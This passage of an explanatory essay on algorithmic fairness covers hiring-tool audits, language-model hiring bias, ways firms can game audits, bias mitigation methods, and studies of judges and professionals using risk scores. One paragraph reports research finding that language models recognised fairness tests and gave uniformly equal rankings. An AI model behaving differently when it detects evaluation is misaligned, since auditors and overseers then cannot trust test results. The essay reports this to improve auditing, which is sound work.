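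Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the affected people and the affected positions, because most applicants didn't state their race and the study had to leave out positions where too few did. Both totals are probably too low. It is less certain that the 10.6% is too low, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows in which direction.

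The study also can't show whether the games predicted good work or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so it provides grounds for an investigation but doesn't establish a legal violation. The records don't show how the same employers would have chosen without the tool, so they don't support the stronger claim in Stanford HAI's summary that such tools increase racial bias.

Impact ratios don't measure whether the same people keep getting rejected. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. In some cases, this was because the same model screened applicants for more than one company, as 42 of the models did.

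### Language models give conflicting results

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, to decide from a CV whether to interview an applicant. Researchers can run paired tests on these models cheaply, using thousands of CVs. But the results conflict even on which groups the models favour. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models that search through CVs favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. It also describes a 2025 study by An and colleagues, of more than 360,000 CVs, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but favoured Black women.

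Part of the explanation is that the models have changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on the same task, using about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs. Each model decided whether to offer phone interviews to applicants in 24,024 pairs, which differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, offered interviews to applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured applicants with Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct the models caused the reversal. That is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal depends on a single model from before 2024.

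The answer also depends on what the auditor asks the model to do. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some models about 89 cents for every dollar for men. An auditor would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gender the models favour by testing only hiring or only pay.

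*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 2,484 CVs, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated salaries, suggested jobs and wrote recommendations. Their salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every combination of model and assigned role, but the suggested jobs differed only slightly in seniority.

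The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions on 300 of the CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. So the stereotyped wording accounted for a good part of the gap. Including such wording is reasonable because real CVs may contain it, but the result then doesn't isolate how models respond to an applicant's sex.

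A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five recent models. When the models had to rank four identical applications under names of different races, they ranked them equally every time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. Asked in an open question what the hobby requests were for, the models described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, about as often as for the requests that varied race. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore treat such ties as uninformative. When they hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

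None of the audit's 36 planned demographic comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference the audit measured. The audit also tested whether its method could find discrimination by adding known disparities to some of the rankings. The method recovered a large disparity almost fully (0.48 of a planted 0.50) but was unreliable for small ones. In hiring, the results ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four, but they did not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or medical care.

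Simple paired tests of recent models therefore suggest that names have small effects, which may favour either group. I would be cautious about relying on this for a real hiring system. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details to the hiring task produced interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates. Paired tests also miss penalties for anything that is more common in one group, such as career gaps.

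### Audits that expire

A hiring tool built on another company's language model can change after the audit without the vendor or the employer doing anything. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured such changes in models that decided whether, and how much, to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name, sex and university. Facchini ran the same test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

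A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name but gave different results. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French over white American names had disappeared. The changes were statistically significant together, but no single change was significant under the strictest test.

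Every model favoured elite graduates in every round, but the size of the bias changed. An old audit would therefore still have shown who benefited, though its exact figures would have been out of date.

Employers may not learn that a model has changed. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer model. The old name kept working, and Google announced the switch in an online list of changes. Facchini found that the companies offering these models promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing one. In the two cases where it was possible to check, the companies had promised six months' notice and gave three. A New York audit can be used for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

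Facchini studied investment decisions, and a degree from an elite university is not a protected characteristic, so the size of the changes may be different in hiring. The study also repeated each model's test only once, so it is hard to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs. These limitations don't change the basic problem, which is that an employer can't know that last year's audit describes this year's tool unless someone records which model produced each decision.

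### How to get a clean result

A firm that wants a good audit result can often get one without changing how its system treats people. This can also happen by accident, if its engineers try several tests and keep the one with the best result.

A firm can pass an audit by choosing which sample to publish. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, a true ratio of 0.75, and the firm tests it on 100 of each. The sample will show a ratio of 0.8 or more, enough to pass, about 37% of the time by chance. If the firm draws five separate samples and publishes the best, it will pass about 90% of the time.

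Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, showed the effect with real mortgage data from Boston. They used software intended to reduce the gap between men and women in favourable predictions, and trained four types of model on each of ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points against 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender could make logistic regression look like the fairest model by reporting only that split.

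The choice of where to test a model can also change the gap an audit finds. When Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from one part of Boston, the gap was 8.7 points there and 30.6 points in another part. A vendor could test its product where the gap is small and sell it everywhere.

The choice of metric can also hide discrimination from an audit. Facchini compared a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with its successor. Among founders who got funding, the advantage of elite graduates in the amount invested fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but their advantage in getting funded at all rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amount invested would have reported a large improvement.

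A firm can get a different fairness score even with the same model and the same metric. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) trained a model to predict which Americans have public health insurance and measured whether its error rates differed by race. They found that choices about how to evaluate a finished model could change its fairness score drastically. They propose calculating the score under every reasonable combination of choices and publishing the whole range, so that a firm can't report only the most favourable result. Somebody would still have to decide which choices are reasonable.

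Nobody knows how often firms deliberately choose which results to publish. Some New York auditors reported that clients had withheld finished audits, so the published audits may well look better than the unpublished ones. But more than half of the published audits contain a low ratio, so firms clearly don't always hide bad results.

### What auditors reply, and what would help

Auditors accept much of the criticism. Some who have done New York audits argue that the audits are not full evaluations of bias. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording let less careful firms choose favourable data. They also found that only a small part of the problems seemed to come from breaking the rules.

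This is a fair defence of auditors who used the median, pooled their data or lacked applicants' race, since the law allows all three, but it does not excuse random scores or inflated claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not say how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and showed every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Software may encourage such verdicts. Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that popular fairness toolkits have the four-fifths rule built in.

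Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems:

- Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately.
- Gerchick and colleagues want audits to include limits for missing data, use the cut-offs that employers really apply, and cover characteristics such as age and disability. They also want a public register that keeps old audits, and better access for auditors, for example through an interface that lets them run any test without seeing the vendor's code.
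- Black and colleagues want firms to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run, including the unfavourable ones.
- Vohra and Ravikiran want auditors of language models to use several question formats and plant a known disparity, to prove that the test can find one.
- Facchini wants every response to state which model produced it, and a new audit whenever the model changes.

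Outside researchers would also need access to vendors' records. pymetrics supplied its data voluntarily and had no right to edit or block the study. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory, as the EU does for very large online platforms.

Testing each position separately would probably expose the most discrimination, but only 772 of the 1,746 pymetrics positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. With 30 applicants in each of two groups and selection rates around 50%, the gap between those rates has to reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant, so small employers would pass with large disparities. Auditors could partly solve this by combining several years of data for the same job, or data for very similar jobs at the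 same employer, and publishing the separate figures alongside the combined one.

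## Do mitigation methods reduce disparities in the model?

If an audit shows that the warehouse software scores women lower than men, the vendor has to correct the model. Premise three is that the correction reduces the disparity. Researchers can test this without an employer's cooperation, because they need only public data, a model and a way to measure the disparity before and after. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications on methods for making these corrections. In tests, corrections often shrink a disparity substantially, but they also fail or backfire often enough that a vendor needs to test its corrected model on new data before claiming an improvement.

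### Why deleting the protected characteristic often fails

The most obvious correction is to delete applicants' sex from the data. Suppose the vendor trains its model on an employer's past decisions about 100 men and 100 women. The recruiters hired 60 of the men and 20 of the women. Ten of the men and 50 of the women had career gaps, which the recruiters ignored.

| | Men hired | Women hired | All applicants hired |
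|---|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 54 of 90 | 10 of 50 | 64 of 140 (46%) |
| Career gap | 6 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 60 (27%) |

A model without data on sex will learn to give lower scores to applicants with career gaps, even though no recruiter penalised a gap. The career gap is a proxy, a neutral feature that is correlated with a protected characteristic. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it will interview 90% of the men and 50% of the women.

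Real data usually contain many proxies. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which models that ignored the protected characteristic were about as unfair as before. An essay by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, gives the example of a parole model that has no data on ethnicity but can still use the number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. A developer who deleted every such feature might have little left to predict with.

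### Where a correction can act

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. The developer gives every combination of sex and result a weight:

weight = number expected if hiring did not depend on sex / actual number

The recruiters hired 40% of all applicants, so without a link between sex and hiring they would have hired 40 men and 40 women.

| | Expected | Actual | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
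| Men hired | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Men rejected | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Women hired | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Women rejected | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |

Each woman the recruiters hired now counts as much as three of the men they hired. In the weighted records, the hiring rate is 40% with or without a career gap, so the model does not learn to penalise gaps. The method works here because these recruiters looked only at sex. If they had also marked people down for career gaps, the weights would not remove that penalty, and women would still score lower on average.

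A developer can also constrain the training. Training normally minimises the model's prediction error, and the developer can add a penalty that grows with the disparity. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to guess each applicant's sex from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the guess is right.

Adjusting thresholds means setting a separate cut-off for each group without changing the model. The recruiter who has time for a hundred files could open those of the 50 highest-scoring men and the 50 highest-scoring women, instead of the 64 men and 36 women a single cut-off would select. This requires only the scores, so an employer can do it with software bought from someone else. Some versions involve chance. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* used a popular free tool that sometimes picks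 between two cut-offs at random, and identical runs gave different predictions until the researcher made each run use the same random numbers. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore get a different answer with the same CV.

The remaining options are to have the model predict something else, or to train many models and pick one with a smaller disparity.

| Correction | What changes | When the developer or employer needs to know people's sex |
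|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The training data | During training |
| Constrained training | The goal of training | During training |
| Separate cut-offs | The decisions based on the scores | At every decision |
| New target | What the model predicts | When testing |
| Search for an alternative | Which model the firm uses | When testing |

### What the benchmarks found

In their 2022 benchmark, Chen and colleagues applied 17 mitigation methods to eight tasks, such as predicting income, reoffending and credit risk. They used seven models for each task and repeated every combination 50 times. Fairness improved by a statistically significant amount in 46% of cases, averaged over four metrics. The share was 59% for differences in selection rates but 24% for differences in overall error rates. In the other 54% of cases, fairness showed no clear change or got worse. In a separate analysis of individual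 runs, fairness and predictive performance both got worse in 25% of runs, so fairness got worse in at least that share.

A smaller disparity doesn't prove that a correction is good, because a model that rejects everyone has no disparity in selection rates. If a vendor rejects a random half of applicants and uses its model only for the rest, the difference in selection rates halves. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with a crude fix of this kind. Reweighting either beat the crude fix or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of runs, while the weakest method did so in 13%. The best method overall was best in only 30% of scenarios, so a vendor can't simply pick the method that wins a benchmark.

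Newer results look better, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight conventional methods, including several recent ones, on six tasks. Averaged over the methods and four types of model, the difference in selection rates fell in every task, by about a third to 60%, while accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. When the models predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, for example, the difference between races fell from 28.7 to 11.6 points.

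The two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues chose methods with a good record, and an average can hide failures. In their income task, adversarial debiasing cut the difference between men's and women's selection rates from 18.1 to 4.8 points, but increased the difference in how often the model correctly identified high-income men and women from 9.6 to 21.8 points. On the COMPAS data, the same method increased the difference in selection rates between the sexes from 28.4 to 34.8 points. Both benchmarks also reuse a few public datasets, one of them from the 1994 US census, so they provide little evidence of how a method would perform on a vendor's own records.

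*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested separate cut-offs on a wider range of data, including bar exam results and loans to farm businesses. When selection rates initially differed by more than 20 points, the correction reduced the difference in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it increased the difference in 3 of 4 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that vendors should probably not apply the correction to a model whose selection rates are already nearly equal.

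The five failures among the 14 were mostly problems of measurement and technique. Four arose because some groups were very small. One test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a single prediction could greatly change the largest difference between groups. When the researcher left out groups of fewer than 30 people, all four failures became improvements. In the fifth case, the tool chose its cut-offs using the same records that the model had trained on and almost memorised, and the difference rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. With cut-offs chosen on other records, it fell to 0.7.

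A careful developer could have avoided these failures, although the tool's own documentation shows the method that caused the fifth one. Even a successful correction can leave a large disparity. On the COMPAS data, with the smallest groups left out, the corrected models' selection rates still differed between groups by 16 to 20 percentage points.

Some of the apparent gains from mitigation methods may come from comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested fairness methods on seven datasets and found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat them. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

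### Predicting illness instead of cost

The strongest case for changing what a model predicts comes from American health care. Health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

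Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to a live system's inputs and scores and to the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred those in roughly the next 42% to their doctors to consider for enrolment. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

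The software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, since sicker people generally cost more. In the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They went to emergency departments nearly twice as often but had fewer outpatient visits. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, so even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have ranked the Black patient lower.

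An auditor who checked the predictions against actual costs could have missed the problem, because the predictions might have been accurate for both races. Separate cut-offs for each race would have admitted more Black patients, but the software would still have ranked patients within each race by cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they later developed a corrected algorithm that was more accurate and much fairer. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also describes gains in accuracy and equity from predicting medical need more directly. Improving equity did not require sacrificing accuracy, because the original software had accurately predicted the wrong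 outcome.

The 46.5% figure is a calculation of who would receive help, and it doesn't show that anyone's care changed. The findings also come from one algorithm at one medical centre. There seems to be no public count of how many health systems later changed what their software predicts, so the national effect on patients is unknown.

Other fields may not have such a good alternative target. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results, which measure illness fairly directly. An employer could train its software to predict job performance instead of recruiters' past decisions, but it has performance records only for the people it hired, and the managers who rated them may also have been biased.

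### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers make many choices that barely affect accuracy, such as which features to include and which random numbers to start training from. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore make mistakes about different people and so have different disparities. Suppose an employer's model has an accuracy of 81% and an impact ratio of 0.70. The vendor trains a few hundred others and finds one with the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.84, and another with 80% accuracy and a ratio of 0.90. The employer can switch to the model with a ratio of 0.84 without losing accuracy. Whether the model with 80% accuracy serves the purpose "about as well" is a legal judgement.

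The best of several hundred results on one set of test data is partly luck, so the vendor needs to measure the chosen model again on fresh data.

In US employment law, these alternatives can decide a case. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe three steps:

1. The rejected applicant shows that the employer's practice has a disparate impact.
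2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant proves that the employer could have met the same need with less disparate impact and without undue hardship.

An applicant who can't complete the last step loses. Taken literally, that step requires her to train a model as good as the vendor's, usually without the vendor's data, computing power or expertise. If she asks for the data or the model, the vendor can object that they are trade secrets.

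Cen and colleagues propose a cheaper way to show that an alternative exists. An expert trains as few as seven small models, each with a different balance between accuracy and equality. A formula then estimates the smallest disparity that a model as large as the vendor's could have at each level of performance. If the disparity in the vendor's model is far above that minimum, better alternatives exist. The expert still needs a small sample of the training data and rough figures for the size of the vendor's model and its training set.

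The idea is promising, but the experiments used artificial data, and the formula so far covers only differences in selection rates. A court might also want to see an actual alternative, not just an estimate that one exists. Vendors can use the same method much more easily because they already have the data and the model.

### Who gains and who loses

A mitigation method can equalise results between two groups by helping one, harming the other, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of image and language tasks in which fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering performance for the better-off group, and in some cases for every group.

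The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in its own experiments, where the methods mostly moved opportunities from advantaged groups to disadvantaged ones. The researchers tested eight methods on 44 combinations of model and task, with the kind of tabular data that lenders and employers often use. Depending on the method, selection rates for disadvantaged groups rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while rates for advantaged groups fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%.

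This is unavoidable when the number of places is fixed, as on the recruiter's list, but a lender can approve more loans. Chen and colleagues applied the best available method only to the disadvantaged groups. This preserved the other groups' results, kept accuracy about the same and raised the overall selection rate by only one percentage point on average. But it also deliberately treats people differently according to their group, which creates a separate legal problem.

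The loan data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* contain an extreme case. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest-income quarter. After the fairness correction, the ratio was 0.97, but predicted defaults had risen from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have turned away about ten times as many people as under the original model. The correction used a different definition of accuracy from the original model, which may explain part of the increase.

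Schools that use software to identify struggling students can run into a similar problem. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) compared six corrections to such an early-warning system. Some narrowed the gaps by changing individual predictions in both directions, so some struggling students whom the system would previously have flagged appeared to be on track and got no help. Others changed very few predictions. One changed 86 of 42,138 when it corrected for one characteristic, none for another and 706 for a third.

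Correcting for one characteristic can also increase the disparity for another, as Chen and colleagues note from earlier research. And a model can have equal selection rates by sex and by race but unequal rates for combinations of the two. Suppose it selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but it is 40% for white women and Black men and 60% for white men and Black women.

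### Corrections that fail in new places

A hospital or employer often buys a model that the vendor corrected using data about other people. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested whether such corrections still work when the model is used on a different population. They first tried 12 methods on artificial data with specific biases planted in it, and the methods generally reduced the biases they target.

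The same toolkit did badly on real patients. Souligne and colleagues trained models to predict strokes within two years among people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The training data came from six US states in 2018 and 2019, and the test data from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Black patients made up 9% of the training data and 28% of the test data, and the stroke rate rose from 7.1% to 14.8%.

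Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the difference in error rates among Black and white men and women. On average, the difference increased by 7.2 percentage points. Combinations of methods increased it by 16.3 points on average, although the best combination cut it from 6.3 points to 1.4 in one model.

The move to new states may not explain all of this, because the experiment can't separate its effect from other causes. The sample was also small. The test data included 679 Black patients, which at the overall stroke rate would mean about 100 strokes, or 50 for each sex, so one missed stroke changes a group's miss rate by about two points. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a correction will work at a new hospital.

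Even small changes in the data can affect how well a mitigation method works. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) applied separate cut-offs to a heart dataset and several slightly different versions of it. The remaining unfairness ranged from 0.03 to 0.25, on a scale where zero means equality. Another method gave stable results on the same data but not always on other data. A buyer therefore needs to test the corrected model on its own patients or applicants, and to repeat the test when that population changes.

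### Correcting language models

The simplest way to reduce bias in a language model is to instruct it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to detailed guidance on fair hiring. With these instructions, the models showed little bias in simple tests with paired CVs.

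The instructions stopped working when the task became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks added details such as the company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points then appeared, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The models' explanations for these decisions sounded neutral, so an employer reading them would not have noticed the bias.

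Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the activations that is associated with race.
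3. While the model assesses a real CV, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction. If the average is 4 for white people and 2 for Black people, every candidate gets 3.
4. Do the same for sex.

The differences in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The correction also worked when the CV gave no name but mentioned a college from which the model could infer race, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. It slightly lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% for another.

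This is better evidence than most mitigation studies offer, because the researchers found the directions in artificial texts and the correction still worked on real CVs. But the method requires access to a model's internal calculations. Employers can get this access if they run the model themselves, but customers of a closed model depend on its developer. The method also targets information about race and sex, so it probably wouldn't remove a penalty for career gaps that the model applies equally to men and women. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

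Some researchers have tried to make language models' predictions from tables of data fairer by including carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that conventional models with conventional corrections did better, and that their differences in selection rates between groups were 48% smaller on average. Using more advanced language models, including GPT-5, did not change the overall result. Earlier studies had reported good results for language models partly because their test data had equal numbers of people from every group. When Li and colleagues replaced such data with data that had a natural mix of people, the average difference in selection rates more than doubled.

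### Legal limits on using protected data

Developers usually need data on race or sex to reduce a disparity reliably, and the legal risk depends largely on when they use that data. Separate cut-off scores for each group carry the most legal risk. If a woman with a score of 62 gets an interview and a man with the same score doesn't, he can argue that this is disparate treatment. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, and a CV-scoring tool may well count as such a test.

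Reweighting is probably easier to defend in court than separate cut-offs. The developer uses applicants' sex during training, but the finished model can give identical CVs from a man and a woman the same score. A search for a less discriminatory alternative is arguably safer still, because it uses data on sex only to compare finished models. Neither method can guarantee a particular result, as separate cut-offs can when an employer applies them directly to its own applicants. A US employer may therefore have to accept a larger remaining disparity to lower its risk of a lawsuit.

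In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act requires providers to delete data on ethnicity once they have corrected the bias. Reweighting the data and searching for another model are reasonably compatible with this requirement, because a provider can finish either before it sells the product. Separate cut-offs by ethnicity are much harder to reconcile with it, because the employer would need every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system. Article 4a also covers only permission to use the data. Equality law still determines whether an employer may treat two applicants with the same score differently.

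## Does a fairer model lead to fairer decisions?

Suppose the vendor corrects the warehouse software, and the recruiter's list now contains 50 men and 50 women instead of 64 and 36. Premise four is that people then get fairer outcomes, and it can fail in three ways. The recruiter may follow the software's advice for some applicants and ignore it for others. A later stage may undo the correction, for example if the interviewing manager prefers men. Or a decision that looks fair today may have unequal effects later, as when a bank lends more to one group and many of the new borrowers default.

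### Do people correct a biased model?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran the experiment in three steps:

1. They paid 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back.
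2. They trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.
3. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

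The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as readily as the fair model.

Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair model, that preference disappeared, and with the generic model, they favoured men. Germans also tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. The fair model did not reduce this nationality bias.

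Few participants followed the models blindly. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Following the models so loosely probably reduced the effect of the generic model's bias in favor of men, but it reduced the effect of the fair model's advice just as much. Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices as strongly with AI as without it.

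Participants had only a few euros at stake and saw only six characteristics of each applicant on a screen. The "fair" model may not have been entirely fair, because income can act as a proxy for gender. Still, the participants were professionals from the fields that the AI Act covers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support this.

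A newer trial at the University of Washington tested racial bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. They did this once without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased suggestions. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. HRD reports that people's choices mirrored the bias and that an intervention reduced the bias by 13%, which would leave most of it in place.

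### Kentucky judges and bail

Judges have more experience than most participants in experiments, and their decisions have real consequences. Under the scoring rules Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, officials answered 12 questions about each defendant, such as whether she had missed court before, and added up the points to get a score from 0 to 24. Judges saw only whether the score counted as low, moderate or high risk.

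*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the state tried to get judges to act on these labels. In the spring of 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail, which a defendant has to post to leave jail. That June, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges could still decide as they liked.

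Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change as a natural experiment, analyzing about 142,000 cases. Officials calculated scores the same way before and after, so Albright could compare the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail about equally often.

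If judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would still have avoided money bail 3.3 percentage points less often, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of the disparity came from how judges used the recommendations.

Albright found that most of the racial difference arose between judges. Judges with more Black defendants had changed their decisions less for everyone. Once the analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the difference did not come mainly from judges reading the same label differently depending on the defendant's race, although there is some support for that explanation. The Intercept (2020), reporting on earlier research in Kentucky, quoted the legal scholar Megan Stevenson as saying that judges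 took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

In a simplified example, two judges treat the races identically, and each releases 30% of defendants without money bail before the law takes effect.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | No money bail after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 900 | 100 | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 300 | 300 | 35% |

Across both courts, 46% of white defendants now avoid money bail, compared with 39% of Black defendants, but there is no racial gap within either judge's decisions.

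The reason the judges differed is less clear. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges in racially mixed places may feel less protected. However, the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether the county is rural. A later version of the paper, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), focuses on judges' incentives and leaves the racial comparison out of its abstract and introduction. The racial result is therefore somewhat less certain than the finding that recommendations change decisions.

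Releases from jail rose less than the change in bail decisions might suggest. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose four points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

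### Virginia judges and sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison after sentencing, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

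The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. They found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

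Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) allows a rough estimate of that second effect. Black defendants got sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score did. Accounting for the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines and the judge who heard the case reduced the difference to about 12%. So those two factors explained more than half of the apparent departure from the scores, but a substantial difference remained.

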